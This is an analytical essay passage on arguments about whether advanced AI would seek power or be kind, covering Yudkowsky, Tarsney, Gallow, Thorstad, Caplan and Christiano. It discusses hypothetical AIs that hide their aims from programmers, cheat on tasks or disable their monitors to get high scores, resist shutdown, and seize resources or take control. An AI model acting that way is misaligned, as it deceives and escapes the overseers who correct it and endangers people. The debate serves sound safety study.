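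Simon's agents settle for an adequate answer because they can't find the best one. They may still want something better, and might accept more computing power if offered it. A machine could instead have a rule to take the first plan with, say, a 99% chance of producing ten paperclips. Buying some wire and bending it would satisfy the rule, but so might building a much more powerful machine that would do anything to make ten paperclips. Yudkowsky therefore considers satisficing unstable, because a satisficer may build or become something that isn't one. The outcome would depend heavily on the order in which the machine thought of plans, as it did for the hungry tribe.

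Training could encourage satisficing by grading answers pass or fail, with no extra reward for doing better than a pass. But developers often want the better answer, and they compete to sell systems that give it. Developers can also halt an agent after a fixed number of steps, which limits its actions while the cap is in place but doesn't make the agent want to stop.

Yudkowsky says that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, OpenAI would call it a failure and build another. If OpenAI stopped, another company would continue. Boudry's comparison with domestication has the same problem, because breeders who select for usefulness have little reason to keep an animal that does as little as it can. They do have a reason to keep one that works hard and rests when told to, which is closer to what developers say they want.

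### A little sunlight

Some people who favour faster AI development argue that the Solar System is so big that a superintelligence would have no need of Earth. Yudkowsky's essay is mainly a reply to this argument. He supposes that the superintelligence surrounds the Sun with solar collectors, so that Earth would get sunlight only through a gap in them. Earth covers about 0.0000000454% of the sky as seen from the Sun, so leaving the gap would mean losing that share of the Sun's energy. The same share of the $170 billion that Yudkowsky attributes to Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, is $77.18. Yudkowsky says that Arnault will not give you $77.18 just because he is rich.

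Yudkowsky also considers whether humans could pay for the sunlight through trade. Two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In his example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make ten hot dogs and 4 hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours for either batch. Each wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes all 60 buns and swaps 30 for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

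The calculation assumes that the Sylvanians will go on living and working on their land, without comparing the value of their work with what the land is worth to Freedonia. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which people sent to the glue factory once cars made their work worth less than their hay. A superintelligence would probably get more out of $77.18 worth of sunlight than humans could produce with it for trade.

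Nate Soares adds in *But why would the AI kill us?* that Earth's living things are themselves a source of energy. He says, from memory, that burning the life on a square metre of land yields about as much energy as ten days of sunlight on the same area. A superintelligence could collect that energy only once. The incentive is tiny and would matter only to an AI that saw no reason not to take it.

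### Whether the billionaire is a fair comparison

Predicting an AI's behavior from a billionaire's would be anthropomorphic, and it wouldn't support Yudkowsky's conclusion here, because Arnault does give money away. One commenter on the essay put the total at around $100 million, which is about 1.3 million times $77.18. An earlier version of the argument used Bill Gates and discussed his charity, but Yudkowsky changed the example because he expected readers to get stuck on it.

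Arnault also has particular reasons to refuse a stranger. Giving $77.18 to everyone on Earth would cost over $600 billion, several times his fortune, whereas humanity would be asking a superintelligence for only one Earth. Another commenter thought that he would probably pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Others replied that a superintelligence would have no special reason to help humans and might have countless other candidates for its generosity, including earlier AIs. Both sides were imagining how a powerful person would respond to a request.

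Yudkowsky later explained that he meant something narrower. If Arnault spent $77 on an expensive biscuit, he would do so because he wanted it, not because he had $170 billion. In the same way, a superintelligence might lose little by sparing Earth's sunlight, but that doesn't give it a reason to spare it. This point is about reasons in general, not human psychology, so it holds without the billionaire example.

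Yudkowsky's other example, the chess program Stockfish, illustrates the point better. Like Deep Blue, it plays hard without any emotion. Someone could build a version that gave pawns away once it was sure of winning, but that would take extra work. But we can't learn from either program how many goals a trained AI will have or how far they will reach.

The size of the Solar System therefore does not protect people from an AI that wants as much as it can get and cares nothing for them, though an AI that cared even slightly might well leave Earth its sunlight. Yudkowsky still has to explain why an AI would want so much. He acknowledges that his story assumes at least one superintelligence would take all the sunlight rather than a few gigawatts. He expects training to produce a jumble of perhaps a hundred wants, at least one of them broad enough that the AI could always satisfy it a little better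 with more energy.

If each of a hundred wants had a 5% chance of being unlimited, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one was unlimited would be 1 − 0.95<sup>100</sup>, or about 99.4%. This explains why Yudkowsky finds contentment so unlikely, but if training on short tasks tended to limit all the wants together, they would not be independent and the chance could be much closer to 5%. A single unlimited want would also have to outweigh any limited wants that conflicted with it. A desire for ten paperclips would stop competing with it once satisfied, but a desire not to break promises would apply each time the AI considered breaking one.

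### Wants that are cheap to meet

Some unintended wants might be easy to satisfy. In an online post from 2026, one writer on AI safety proposed that developers identify such wants and satisfy them, as long as they don't catch the AI undermining their control. The most likely one is a desire for a high score on each task, which training might well produce. If the AI wants a training update based on a high score, and doesn't mind whether anyone uses the updated model, developers can calculate the update and discard it. Doing so for every output would raise the cost of running the model by about 70%.

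The post compares an AI's want for a high score to hunger. Nobody designed hunger to make people good, but it is compatible with being good if there is enough to eat. A hungry person may lie or steal for food, and an AI that wants a high score may cheat on a task or disable the system that monitors it. Giving the AI the score anyway would remove that reason for cheating. It might also let the AI concentrate on the work, which would matter most for tasks that are hard for people to check.

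The first condition is that the AI's unintended wants are easy to satisfy. If nine-tenths of its motivation came from wanting high scores and one-tenth from wanting long-term power, then once its desire for scores was satisfied, the desire for power would direct most of what it did. The writer expects an AI with only modest wants to admit to them if it trusts its developers, but an ambitious AI would have reason to claim that its wants were modest too. When the writer tried a version of the procedure on Claude Opus 4.6, the model generally denied having preferences of its own, though in one of two attempts it reluctantly chose a donation to charity. This is weak evidence either way, because training also influences what a model says about itself.

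The AI must also believe that its developers will keep their side of the arrangement. Suppose it values the promised reward 99% as much as successfully taking control, and values a failed attempt at nothing. If it is 90% sure the developers will deliver the reward, cooperating is worth 0.99 × 0.9, or about 0.89, and it will try to take control only if it thinks its chance of success is above 89%. If it is only 30% sure, a 30% chance of success is enough. Developers who break small promises to an AI today could therefore make later systems more dangerous.

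The arrangement may also make the AI less useful, because a system that has already received its reward may give up sooner when its code keeps failing. Developers could train it to try harder, but this might give it wants they can no longer easily satisfy.

Even if the arrangement worked, it would eventually fail. The post acknowledges that an AI vastly more powerful than humanity would be at high risk of taking control, even if its wants were easy to satisfy. It could secure high scores for itself and would no longer need anyone to give them. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the stronger side keeps cooperating only while it gains from it. If the AI also wanted to be certain that the scores would never stop, it would be in the same position as the machine with ten paperclips.

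## The symmetry argument and how strong it is

Pinker, LeCun and Zador argue that a machine has no reason to be ambitious because it did not evolve as we did. Pessimists apply the same reasoning to kindness and modesty:

1. Human aggression, including the wish to dominate others, is a product of our species' evolutionary history.
2. Human restraint is a product of the same history.
3. An AI does not share that history.
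4. So we should expect neither aggression nor restraint in an AI by default, that is, unless something else produces it.

The argument is awkward for these critics because they already hold that the wish to dominate comes from evolution and that machines did not evolve. The pessimist only has to add that restraint evolved too, and the evidence for that is good.

But the words "by default" limit the conclusion. Aeroplanes did not evolve, yet they have wings because engineers add them to help heavy things fly. A machine's lack of our history therefore removes one reason to expect a trait, but does not show that the trait will be absent. An AI might act aggressively because aggression was useful to it, or show restraint because somebody trained it to.

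The argument shows only that an AI's lack of aggression is no evidence of restraint. In a person it would be some evidence, since people who never pick fights are often considerate in other ways too. A pocket calculator also lacks aggression, but that is no evidence that it is considerate.

Many pessimists also say that an AI without human restraint would be dangerous. This doesn't follow from the four steps without a further premise about what an AI would do if nothing held it back. A calculator has no restraint and threatens nobody. Something without restraint can still be dangerous even if it isn't aggressive, as when a landslide buries a village. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that an AI could cause a catastrophe without any hostility, but that this doesn't mean every capable AI must seek power.

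### What an AI with neither trait would do

The answer depends mostly on what the AI wants, and for how long.

| The AI's goals | Example | What it would do with neither aggression nor restraint | What restraint would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lasting goals | A program that translates whatever text it receives | Stop when the text ends | Very little |
| Narrow or short-term goals | A machine that fetches a quart of milk as fast as it can | Finish the job, perhaps doing damage on the way | Care about the damage |
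| Open-ended goals | A machine that calculates as many digits of π as it can | Gather computers and energy, and remove anyone likely to interrupt, if it can do so cheaply enough | Possibly the only thing that protects people |

A capable AI might have no lasting goals. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, asks why a superintelligence couldn't play chess, manage someone's finances and direct air traffic without wanting to do any of these things. He calls this a fair concern but sets it aside for the sake of argument. Tarsney excludes such systems from his model, reasoning that a system equally satisfied with every outcome has in effect no final goals and hardly counts as an agent, so his results don't apply to them. But he expects people to build agents, because a system that can carry out complicated plans by itself can replace human labour.

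Pessimists say that the symmetry breaks in their favour when goals are open-ended. More electricity would help a machine calculate π, make paperclips or search for a cure for cancer. Leaving the power station's owners alone would help with these only while the owners could retaliate or had something to offer. Pessimists conclude that most goals give an agent a reason to seek power, but only a few, such as goals that include other people's welfare, give it a reason for restraint.

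Most goals also give an agent a reason to *look* restrained, as with Carlsmith's schemers. Yudkowsky (2016) expects a paperclip-making AI to persuade its programmers that it is friendly and to hide its real aims until it is almost certain of winning.

### Whether power follows from almost any goal

Tarsney makes the pessimists' claim precise. He imagines an agent that moves through a series of choices and chance events to one of a limited number of outcomes. The agent weights each outcome's value by its probability and takes the route with the highest total. Tarsney treats power as the range of outcome probabilities that the agent can bring about.

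Suppose there are three possible outcomes. An agent in a weak position can give its preferred outcome a 40% chance, leaving 30% for each of the others. In a strong position, it can give that outcome a 60% chance, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 has an expected value of 0.4 in the weak position and 0.6 in the strong one. Unless an agent values all three outcomes equally, it does better in the strong position because it can shift probability towards the outcome it likes most.

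Tarsney proves that the same holds whenever a position widens an agent's range in every direction. He also shows that the agent will take some risk to reach such a position. The proof doesn't assume that the agent enjoys power. In the example, the agent that values a single outcome would accept up to a one-in-three risk of total failure, because a two-thirds chance of 0.6 is worth the 0.4 it already expects.

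An agent might also dislike power for its own sake, as some people do. Tarsney thinks that if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, we should consider an aversion to power as likely as an attraction to it. This is the best version of the claim that the symmetry breaks in the pessimists' favor, because the two possibilities cancel out and the usefulness of power remains as a reason to expect an agent to seek it. Tarsney offers equal likelihood only as a natural assumption and says that the question needs its own paper.

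His proof is less helpful when a choice widens an agent's range in some directions and narrows it in others, as most real choices do. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and an agent must choose between two abilities. It can rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise any one outcome to 25%, leaving the others at one in twelve each. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the rest equally should choose to rule one out, because it is then certain to get a result it likes, rather than about 92% likely. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest should choose to raise one, which gives it a 25% chance of getting what it wants instead of 11%. Without knowing whether the agent likes most of the outcomes or only a few, we can't say which ability it would choose.

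Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from somebody else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they would go along with any other topping one of them suggested. Each of them has complete power over the order, and nobody has lost any. People fight over power when they want different things and won't give way, so the pessimists' case also depends on how far an AI's wants conflict with ours.

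Gallow grants the pessimists a good deal but reaches a much weaker result. He supposes that a superintelligence called Sia has desires drawn at random from all possible desires. On this assumption, the expected appeal to Sia is the same for every possible future. Any given future is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount. How much Sia likes one future is also independent of how much it likes another.

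Suppose Sia must either seize a power station or carry on with its sums. Gallow proves that Sia is equally likely to prefer either. For any set of desires Sia might have, there is an equally likely mirror image in which every future that was better than average is worse than average by the same amount, and vice versa. The mirror image reverses Sia's preference. The same goes for any other pair of actions, however much power one of them would bring.

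With three or more options, Sia can be slightly more likely to choose an action with a predictable result. Suppose one action leads to a single certain future, and each of two others is a coin flip between two futures. If our guesses about how much Sia values each future follow a bell curve, the chance that it chooses the certain action is about 37%, against about 32% for each coin flip. A coin flip is less often the best option because its value is the average of two futures' values, which tends to be middling.

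This is hardly a bias towards conquest. Gallow points out that if Sia improved its own mind, it would find its future choices harder to foresee, and that if Sia was very disruptive, its survival might leave more to chance than its destruction. He also finds that Sia will tend to keep its present desires and to take steps that leave it more choices later. If one step leads to three later plans and another to only one, and all four plans are equally likely to suit Sia best, it will take the first step three times in four.

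Seeking power usually leaves an agent with more plans to choose from, but also with less predictable results. In an online discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea which of these two opposing biases would be stronger in the decision a reader had described.

Other philosophers doubt even the parts of the thesis that Gallow keeps. Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises a more basic objection. Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and the paper argues that neither of the main accounts in the literature supports a dangerous form of convergence.

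### Why Tarsney and Gallow disagree

Most of the difference between Tarsney and Gallow stems from whether an AI can care *how* an outcome comes about. Tarsney assumes, as an idealisation, that an agent that survives and does nothing will reach the same outcomes as one that is destroyed. The survivor could also act, so survival can only add to its options. Gallow treats each action as leading to its own futures. On his account, a machine that calculates π might prefer not to stop calculating, even briefly, to take anyone's computers.

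Gallow is right that an AI could have such preferences, but his assumptions also allow some very disorderly ones. If Sia loves a future with a million paperclips, we can't infer anything about how it would feel about a million and one. An AI trained to get results will probably have more orderly preferences, and more resources would help satisfy many of them.

However, a pessimist who answers Gallow in this way no longer argues from ignorance. The claim that trained AIs will have orderly, open-ended wants is about how people make them, and it needs evidence from training. Gallow also warns against testing the thesis on the few goals that happen to come to mind, which he considers an illicit form of anthropomorphism. Even goals that seem as alien as paperclips and digits of π came to a human mind, and both happen to be things one can always have more of.

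### From a useful thing to a catastrophe

An AI might not think power worth pursuing even if power would help it. Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the wealth less than the time it would take. Some people reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth and technology with much less sacrifice. Gallow answers that what counts as a sacrifice depends on what an agent wants, so this reply assumes something about the superintelligence's desires. His answer is only partly convincing, because the time a task takes depends on an AI's abilities, even though the value it places on that time depends on its goals.

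Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that even if many intelligent agents pursue power, it doesn't follow that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control of its future. He would like more money, for example, because it would help with many of his goals. But he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

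A pessimist will notice that human restraint keeps Thorstad out of the bank, and that by the symmetry argument we should not expect such restraint in a machine. The example would invite the counter-charge if it were a prediction about AI, but it is only meant to show that an agent may leave a useful thing alone because it wants other things more. Unlike the π machine in the table, which has only one goal, a trained AI may want many things, and the pessimist has to explain why none of them would stop it from taking something useful.

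Thorstad also argues that a small error in an AI's goals need not be catastrophic. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would have a goal its makers did not intend, but it would be harmless. A catastrophe would require an AI that hardly minded disempowering humanity, or that wanted something else enough to do so anyway. He accepts that smaller errors happen. One agent was rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. But he thinks such mistakes become rarer and narrower as systems grow more capable and train on a wider range of situations.

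As an illustration, he asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give every person tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons. This is good evidence that the model understood the moral objection. But Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a capable AI to understand what people want, and doubt it would care.

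Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad concentrates on a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which he illustrates with an agent that can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down. Each room contains several states that the agent can move between, but shutting down leaves it in one state permanently. Of all the ways to rearrange the rewards among the states, at least as many favour entering a room as favour shutting down, because the rooms contain more states that could have a high reward.

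Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it might count sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Developers could then deal with the threat by telling their AIs about Dreamland. But if a sophisticated AI would see that counting sheep in one state is much like counting them in another, the number of states is a poor guide to what it will choose, and the theorem doesn't show that AIs will resist shutdown either.

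He makes a similar point about a man who can help an old woman across the street or rob her. Suppose the man values helping her at 1 and robbing her at −100. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, then 18 of the 24 ways to assign the four values to the four actions would make him prefer a crime. But adding crimes to the list doesn't make him more likely to commit one. Nobody assigned his values by shuffling them, so giving every assignment equal weight is the wrong measure of what he is likely to do.

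The theorem is also mainly about avoiding shutdown. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad concludes that nobody can derive dangerous power-seeking without substantial assumptions about how an AI works, how it learns values and what it trains on. Tarsney, who is more sympathetic to the thesis, also says he himself has given no reason to regard the goals of real AIs as random. Convergence does give the pessimists an advantage over those who expect restraint for no reason. To turn that advantage into a forecast, they have to argue that real AIs will have open-ended goals and a good chance of gaining something close to absolute power, and that nothing else those AIs want will stop them.

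### How the symmetry may break for the optimists

An optimist can use the same table to argue that an AI's lack of restraint doesn't matter if the AI wants nothing. A reader of Yudkowsky's 2016 essay, who had bet him that AI would not destroy the world, argued that real AIs, which humans would create and raise in a human world, would not pursue a goal in the relevant sense. On this view, the orthogonality thesis and instrumental convergence may be sound but irrelevant to the machines people build. This position is reasonable as long as people build only machines without such goals, but it would not cover the agents that Tarsney expects companies to want.

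Alternatively, developers might deliberately train AI to have restraint. The symmetry argument can't rule this out, because it concerns what to expect when nobody has tried. For the same reason, it can't show that restraint would be harder to train than other traits.

Yudkowsky gives separate reasons for expecting it to be hard, and compares the work to several kinds of engineering:

- A rocket undergoes much greater stresses than a bridge, so the care that keeps a bridge standing will not stop a rocket from exploding. Methods that work on weaker AI systems may fail in the same way when the systems become superhuman.
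- A space probe on its way to Neptune is beyond the reach of repair. Its makers can send new software only if the antenna still works, and a sufficiently capable AI with a serious flaw might likewise prevent its makers from correcting it.
- A cryptographer has to assume that clever opponents will look for any weakness in a code. If an AI's goals are slightly wrong, its own intelligence may search for gaps in the safety measures around it.

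These reasons would be just as good if humans had never evolved any restraint. They concern how hard it is to build something reliably, so an optimist has to answer them with evidence about engineering. Neither side gains anything here by accusing the other of anthropomorphism.

### Caplan's reply to Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky wrote his 2016 essay to challenge the economist Bryan Caplan, who had asked why unfriendly AI should worry people more than other disasters. Yudkowsky listed four statements and asked which of them Caplan denied. The first was that an AI is not automatically nice. The second was that it doesn't need to hate people to harm them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. The third was that AIs might become much more capable very quickly, and the fourth was that the first three together make unfriendly AI a critical problem.

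Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" but called this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He argued that Yudkowsky's conclusion follows only if AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." Caplan found this plausible, but only because many governments would build such AIs deliberately, and he thought the prospect no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

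This is a good reply to anyone who treats the symmetry argument as a complete case for alarm. People live with plenty of creatures and institutions that nobody could call automatically nice, but mostly by means that work among near-equals, such as laws, competition and the threat of taking their business elsewhere. Swami, a reader of Caplan's post, objected that humans are drawn towards niceness within their groups because they depend on one another. Swami wrote that "the niceness requirement is gone" if a superintelligent AI does not depend on us.

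Caplan had also replied "Agree" to the statement about atoms. Another reader pointed out that this seems to make dangerously un-nice AIs easy to create by accident, without a malevolent government. Yudkowsky asked Caplan why he wasn't worried. Did he think that a paperclip-making machine smarter than humans would not be dangerous, that such machines would never become much smarter than humans, or that only governments would build them?

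In his original post, Caplan rejected Yudkowsky's conclusion, but of its three premises he rejected only the one about rapid gains in capability. He thought the economist Robin Hanson had won a debate with Yudkowsky on that subject, and said he would be grateful for self-driving cars by the time his younger son could drive, ten years later. His calm therefore depended much more on a forecast of how strong AIs would become than on any view of their character. If AIs stay roughly as strong as people, Tarsney's results also suggest that we can predict little about what they will do from the fact that power is useful.

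Caplan and Yudkowsky then made a bet, which Caplan (2017) announced that January. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if nonaligned AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. If Caplan wins, his return will be about 5.5% a year above inflation, so the bet works partly as a loan and is only weak evidence of how likely either man thinks the disaster is.

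### The burden of proof

Caplan and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what to expect before hearing any argument. Yudkowsky accepted that technology had been good for people for a long time, as Caplan's comparison with industrialisation implied, but he pointed out that human brains had done all of it. He compared relying on that record to drawing billiard balls from one barrel and assuming that a different barrel holds the same kind. He said he would need to learn some new fact before he expected AI to turn out well. Thorstad instead puts the burden of proof on those who claim that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, because he considers this a strong claim that needs a correspondingly strong argument.

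The symmetry argument only removes a reason for expecting a particular outcome. Anyone who predicts conquest or contentment still has to explain what would cause it, so the argument doesn't settle who is right.

The claim that a power-seeking AI is a serious possibility needs much less support. Passengers don't need proof that an engine will fail before they refuse to board, and Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. But a bare possibility isn't enough. Caplan complained that there is always a "possibility" of Yudkowsky's scenarios, and asked for a probability with a date attached. Yudkowsky agreed in the comments that only probabilities matter, but declined to forecast the year such an AI would arrive. Neither the symmetry argument nor instrumental convergence gives the probability Caplan wanted, since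 both leave open what goals people will give to AIs.

### Which optimists the counter-charge hits

The counter-charge works best against people who argue that an AI without human ambition would be modest or contented. One reader of Caplan's post, arguing that there was probably nothing to worry about, quoted the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. Schmidhuber said that superintelligent AIs will be "mostly interested in other supersmart AIs, not in humans", just as politicians are interested in other politicians and goats in other goats. He added that people are much smarter than ants but don't exterminate them, except for the few that invade their homes.

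This argument assumes that AI, which did not evolve, will share a habit of social animals, which evolved among others of their kind. Even if AI did share it, that would be little comfort, since builders don't check a site for ants. The first objection also applies to Pinker's suggestion that AI might naturally develop along female lines, to the extent that he meant it seriously.

The charge of anthropomorphic optimism does not apply to people who claim only that AI would lack human drives. When Boudry says that an intelligent machine might sit there doing nothing, he does not attribute modesty or any other human virtue to it. Nor does the reader who denied that real AIs would have goals. But neither of them could conclude that a machine with open-ended goals would be safe merely because it lacked human drives, since a machine can pursue a goal without them, as Deep Blue did when it took Kasparov's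 pieces with no wish to prove itself.

It also does not apply to optimists such as Heylighen and Boudry when they explain what would cause the restraint they expect. They may be wrong about what training does, but they are not imagining themselves in the machine's place.

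## Whether one kind species is evidence that AI will be kind

Optimists can also argue from how humans behave, without imagining themselves in a machine's place. Humans are the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they are at least slightly kind to creatures that can do nothing for them. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that this should make people much less sure that a powerful AI would care nothing about humans. He was disputing the views of Nate Soares and Yudkowsky in comments on a post by Soares. Soares replied at length and Yudkowsky briefly.

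Christiano objected to one step in the pessimists' case, the claim that an AI in control would care so little about people that it would use them for their atoms. He still thought society should strongly avoid an AI takeover, and that allowing one would be a serious and irreversible decision even if it didn't kill billions of people.

### A millionth and a trillionth

Christiano used "kind" more narrowly than most people do, to describe an agent that spends some of its resources on helping the weak agents that happen to exist get what they want. A landowner who keeps cows because they look good in a meadow isn't being kind to them, since he might think cow-shaped statues look better. A kind person may still kill a cow for food, but not for an arbitrarily small benefit. Christiano measured kindness by the share of resources an agent would spend this way, and he was interested only in tiny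 shares, enough for a trivial effort but no real sacrifice.

He thought it safe to say that humanity would spend much more than a millionth of its resources on this. The world economy produces roughly $100 trillion a year, so a millionth is about $100 million, and some large animal charities each spend more than that. He took Yudkowsky and Soares to be about 90% sure that an AI would spend less than a trillionth. That is more than a million times smaller than the share he attributed to humanity, the only example available, and he could not see what justified their confidence.

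He also had a reason to expect small amounts of kindness to survive in a mind. An animal that gives up a millionth of its food has almost exactly as many young as one that gives up nothing, so natural selection has almost no effect on kindness at that level. Whether such slight kindness appears depends on accidents in how a mind forms. People have many loosely connected preferences, and the more of these a mind has, the more likely it is that at least one is kind.

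### Painting the target afterwards

Christiano listed several objections to this inference. One is that it resembles the trick of the Texas sharpshooter, who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the bullet hole. Any evolved species might look at its own peculiarities and conclude that intelligent beings generally share them.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 1% chance that kindness is common, occurring in half of all intelligent species, and a 99% chance that it is rare, occurring in one in a million. They then examine one species, chosen without regard to kindness, and find that it is kind. This finding is 500,000 times more likely if kindness is common than if it is rare, so they should now be about 99.98% sure that it is common. But if the objection is right and they could only have examined a kind species, they were certain to find kindness either way and should stay at 1%.

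Christiano replied that humans would ask whether AI will be kind even if they weren't kind themselves, because any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it. By contrast, only a species that loved art would think to ask whether its AI would love art too, so the human love of art is poor evidence about other minds.

This seems right about the question itself, but some bias could remain. If only species with a little kindness can cooperate well enough to develop computers, then every species that asks whether AI will be kind will itself be at least a little kind. Its own kindness would then be little evidence about its machines, which don't have to build a civilisation from nothing.

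A different objection is that human kindness is a misfiring of something else, such as care for relatives or attachment to babies. Christiano answered that developers will shape AI by selection, for example by rewarding it for doing what people like, and that this could misfire into kindness too. Without knowing the results, he thought, we would have no more reason to expect kindness from evolution than from training. He also thought the incentives against kindness were, if anything, stronger for humans. His answer is less convincing where training rewards only the appearance of kindness, since the scheming AIs Carlsmith describes would also earn that reward.

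Some people attribute human kindness to the genome, which is too small to specify a brain in detail and so relies on crude rules. Christiano pointed out that training also produces crude results. People can easily tell relatives from strangers and the powerful from the weak, yet they care a little about all of them, so human kindness isn't simply a failure to tell individuals apart.

Others argue that kindness is so unlikely to begin with that one example can't change much. In the extreme version of this view, kindness is one arbitrary goal among trillions, no likelier than a desire for some pointless shape. Christiano thought this relied too much on a guess about which minds are easy to produce, and that an actual kind species was stronger evidence than that guess. If kindness were that rare, we would be extremely unlikely to find it in the only case anyone has examined.

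### Ten causes of kindness

Yudkowsky's answer was that human kindness had many causes, most of them accidents that would not recur in a machine. Christiano counted about ten in his account and summarised some of them:

- Early humans needed to trade favours.
- They weren't clever enough to keep exact accounts of favours and family relationships, so they relied on rough feelings.
- Their allies were mostly the people nearby, so it made sense to be nice to whoever was around.
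- They understood other people by imagining being them.
- They came to believe in religions and in objective moral truths for reasons that could have gone otherwise.
- Evolution had little time to go on shaping them once they were clever enough to reason their way past their feelings.

Yudkowsky and Soares later gave their own version in *Human Values Are Contingent*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book. They guess that our ancestors had to predict one another to tell friends from traitors, and could use their own brains as models of everyone else's. Imagining others this way can stir our own feelings, so people wince when they see someone drop a rock on their toe. An AI starts without toes, pain or a brain like ours, so it has to learn about people as something unlike itself, and it can do this without any equivalent of the wince.

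The supplement also describes aliens who became good at mathematics before they lived in large groups. These aliens might calculate that one neighbour shares 50% of their ancestry and another 12.5%, and never develop a general goodwill that could extend to strangers. Yudkowsky and Soares point to accidents of culture too. They think the Christian belief that all souls are equal before God played a part in ending slavery, and they aren't sure humanity would have reached the idea of equal moral worth without something like it. They would be saddened but not shocked to learn that only 1% of alien species cared about outsiders, and they expect much worse odds for AI.

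Christiano drew the opposite conclusion from the list. Nobody had shown that the human versions of these causes were unusually good at producing kindness, and each seemed to contribute a little on its own, without needing a special combination of them all. He reasoned that if one species has ten separate sources of kindness, other species will probably have several too, though not the same ones.

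The disagreement is partly about how the causes of kindness combine. If there are ten possible causes, each present or absent independently of the others, the chance that a species ends up kind depends heavily on how many of them are needed.

| Chance of each cause | All ten needed | At least five needed | One is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 0.2% | 65% |
| 30% | 1 in 170,000 | 15% | 97% |
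| 50% | 0.1% | 62% | 99.9% |

For tiny amounts of kindness, the last column seems the most relevant, since one weak source might be enough. Christiano added that species can differ enormously in a trait that depends on one cause, but when a trait is the sum of many causes, high and low contributions tend to cancel out and most species end up near the middle. A longer list of causes therefore makes it less likely that humans are outliers.

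His argument works better for aliens than for machines, because the causes of human kindness are not independent of one another. A machine that never lived in a band or needed allies lacks several of them for that one reason. In an earlier essay on the same subject, Soares also pointed out that feelings of kindness are only one way to do what they did for our ancestors. Agents can also earn trust through a record of honesty, or by having minds that others can read.

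Christiano therefore gave separate reasons why AI might be kind. Being kind to humans is a good way for a system to succeed in training, the system learns by imitating humans, many of whom are kind, and people strongly expect it to seem kind. Yudkowsky expected such influences to produce distorted substitutes for kindness. Evolution favored people who ate nourishing food and had children, but people now also like ice cream and use condoms. Christiano replied that similar and apparently weaker influences had left humans kind even in conditions very unlike the ones in which they evolved. Together, these examples show that a distorted substitute is possible but not inevitable, without establishing which outcome to expect from AI.

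### Training that never stops

Christiano found one of the pessimists' arguments compelling. Evolution shaped human feelings when our ancestors were much less able to see past them, and it has had little time to act since. He thought that if evolution had kept shaping people as they became more intelligent, they would eventually have stopped being so kind. Developers keep training an AI while it becomes more intelligent, so any kindness it has may not be protected in the same way.

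He added the condition that kindness must be a real disadvantage in the training tasks. Wishing readers well does not hurt the performance of a system that translates instruction manuals, but a system rewarded for getting the best price from a seller would score lower whenever it took pity on the seller, and enough training would teach it not to. Christiano accepted that long training on cases where kindness is a serious liability would eventually remove it.

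Later in the debate, one commenter suggested that competition between AI systems, which Hendrycks expected to make them selfish, might also wear away a tiny concern for humans after training. Another replied that an AI could care a little about humans and still compete as hard as any other by postponing its kindness until it was safe, so competition would not select against that concern.

The second commenter, however, thought that AI systems in an all-out race might build so much industry that the waste heat boiled the oceans. People would then need enormous shelters to survive, and an AI willing to spend a millionth or a billionth of its resources on them might not be spending enough to build the shelters. The commenter was fairly optimistic that AI systems would agree on limits before things went that far.

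### What it means to give someone what they want

Soares accepted part of Christiano's argument. He thought there was a decent chance that people now alive would have an enjoyable future if an AI spent a trillionth of its resources on satisfying weak agents in precisely the right way. But he doubted that an AI would do so in precisely the right way, and he preferred to call the trait "pseudokindness" because "kindness" suggested too much.

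An AI might, for example, grant every human's wishes within a fixed budget. Soares imagined that only the most careful people would survive this, because the rest would wish for something that ruined them. He also asked what such an AI would do for a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up. An AI could look at what people say they want, what they choose, or what they would choose if they were wiser, and these can be very different. Soares thought an AI could work out which one people would prefer it to use, but he worried that most ways of caring about people's preferences would not lead it to use that one.

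He also denied that humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship. He guessed that humans who met a young alien species would teach it about friendship before granting its wishes. If so, humans, the only observed case, don't have the trait, and Christiano's inference has no basis.

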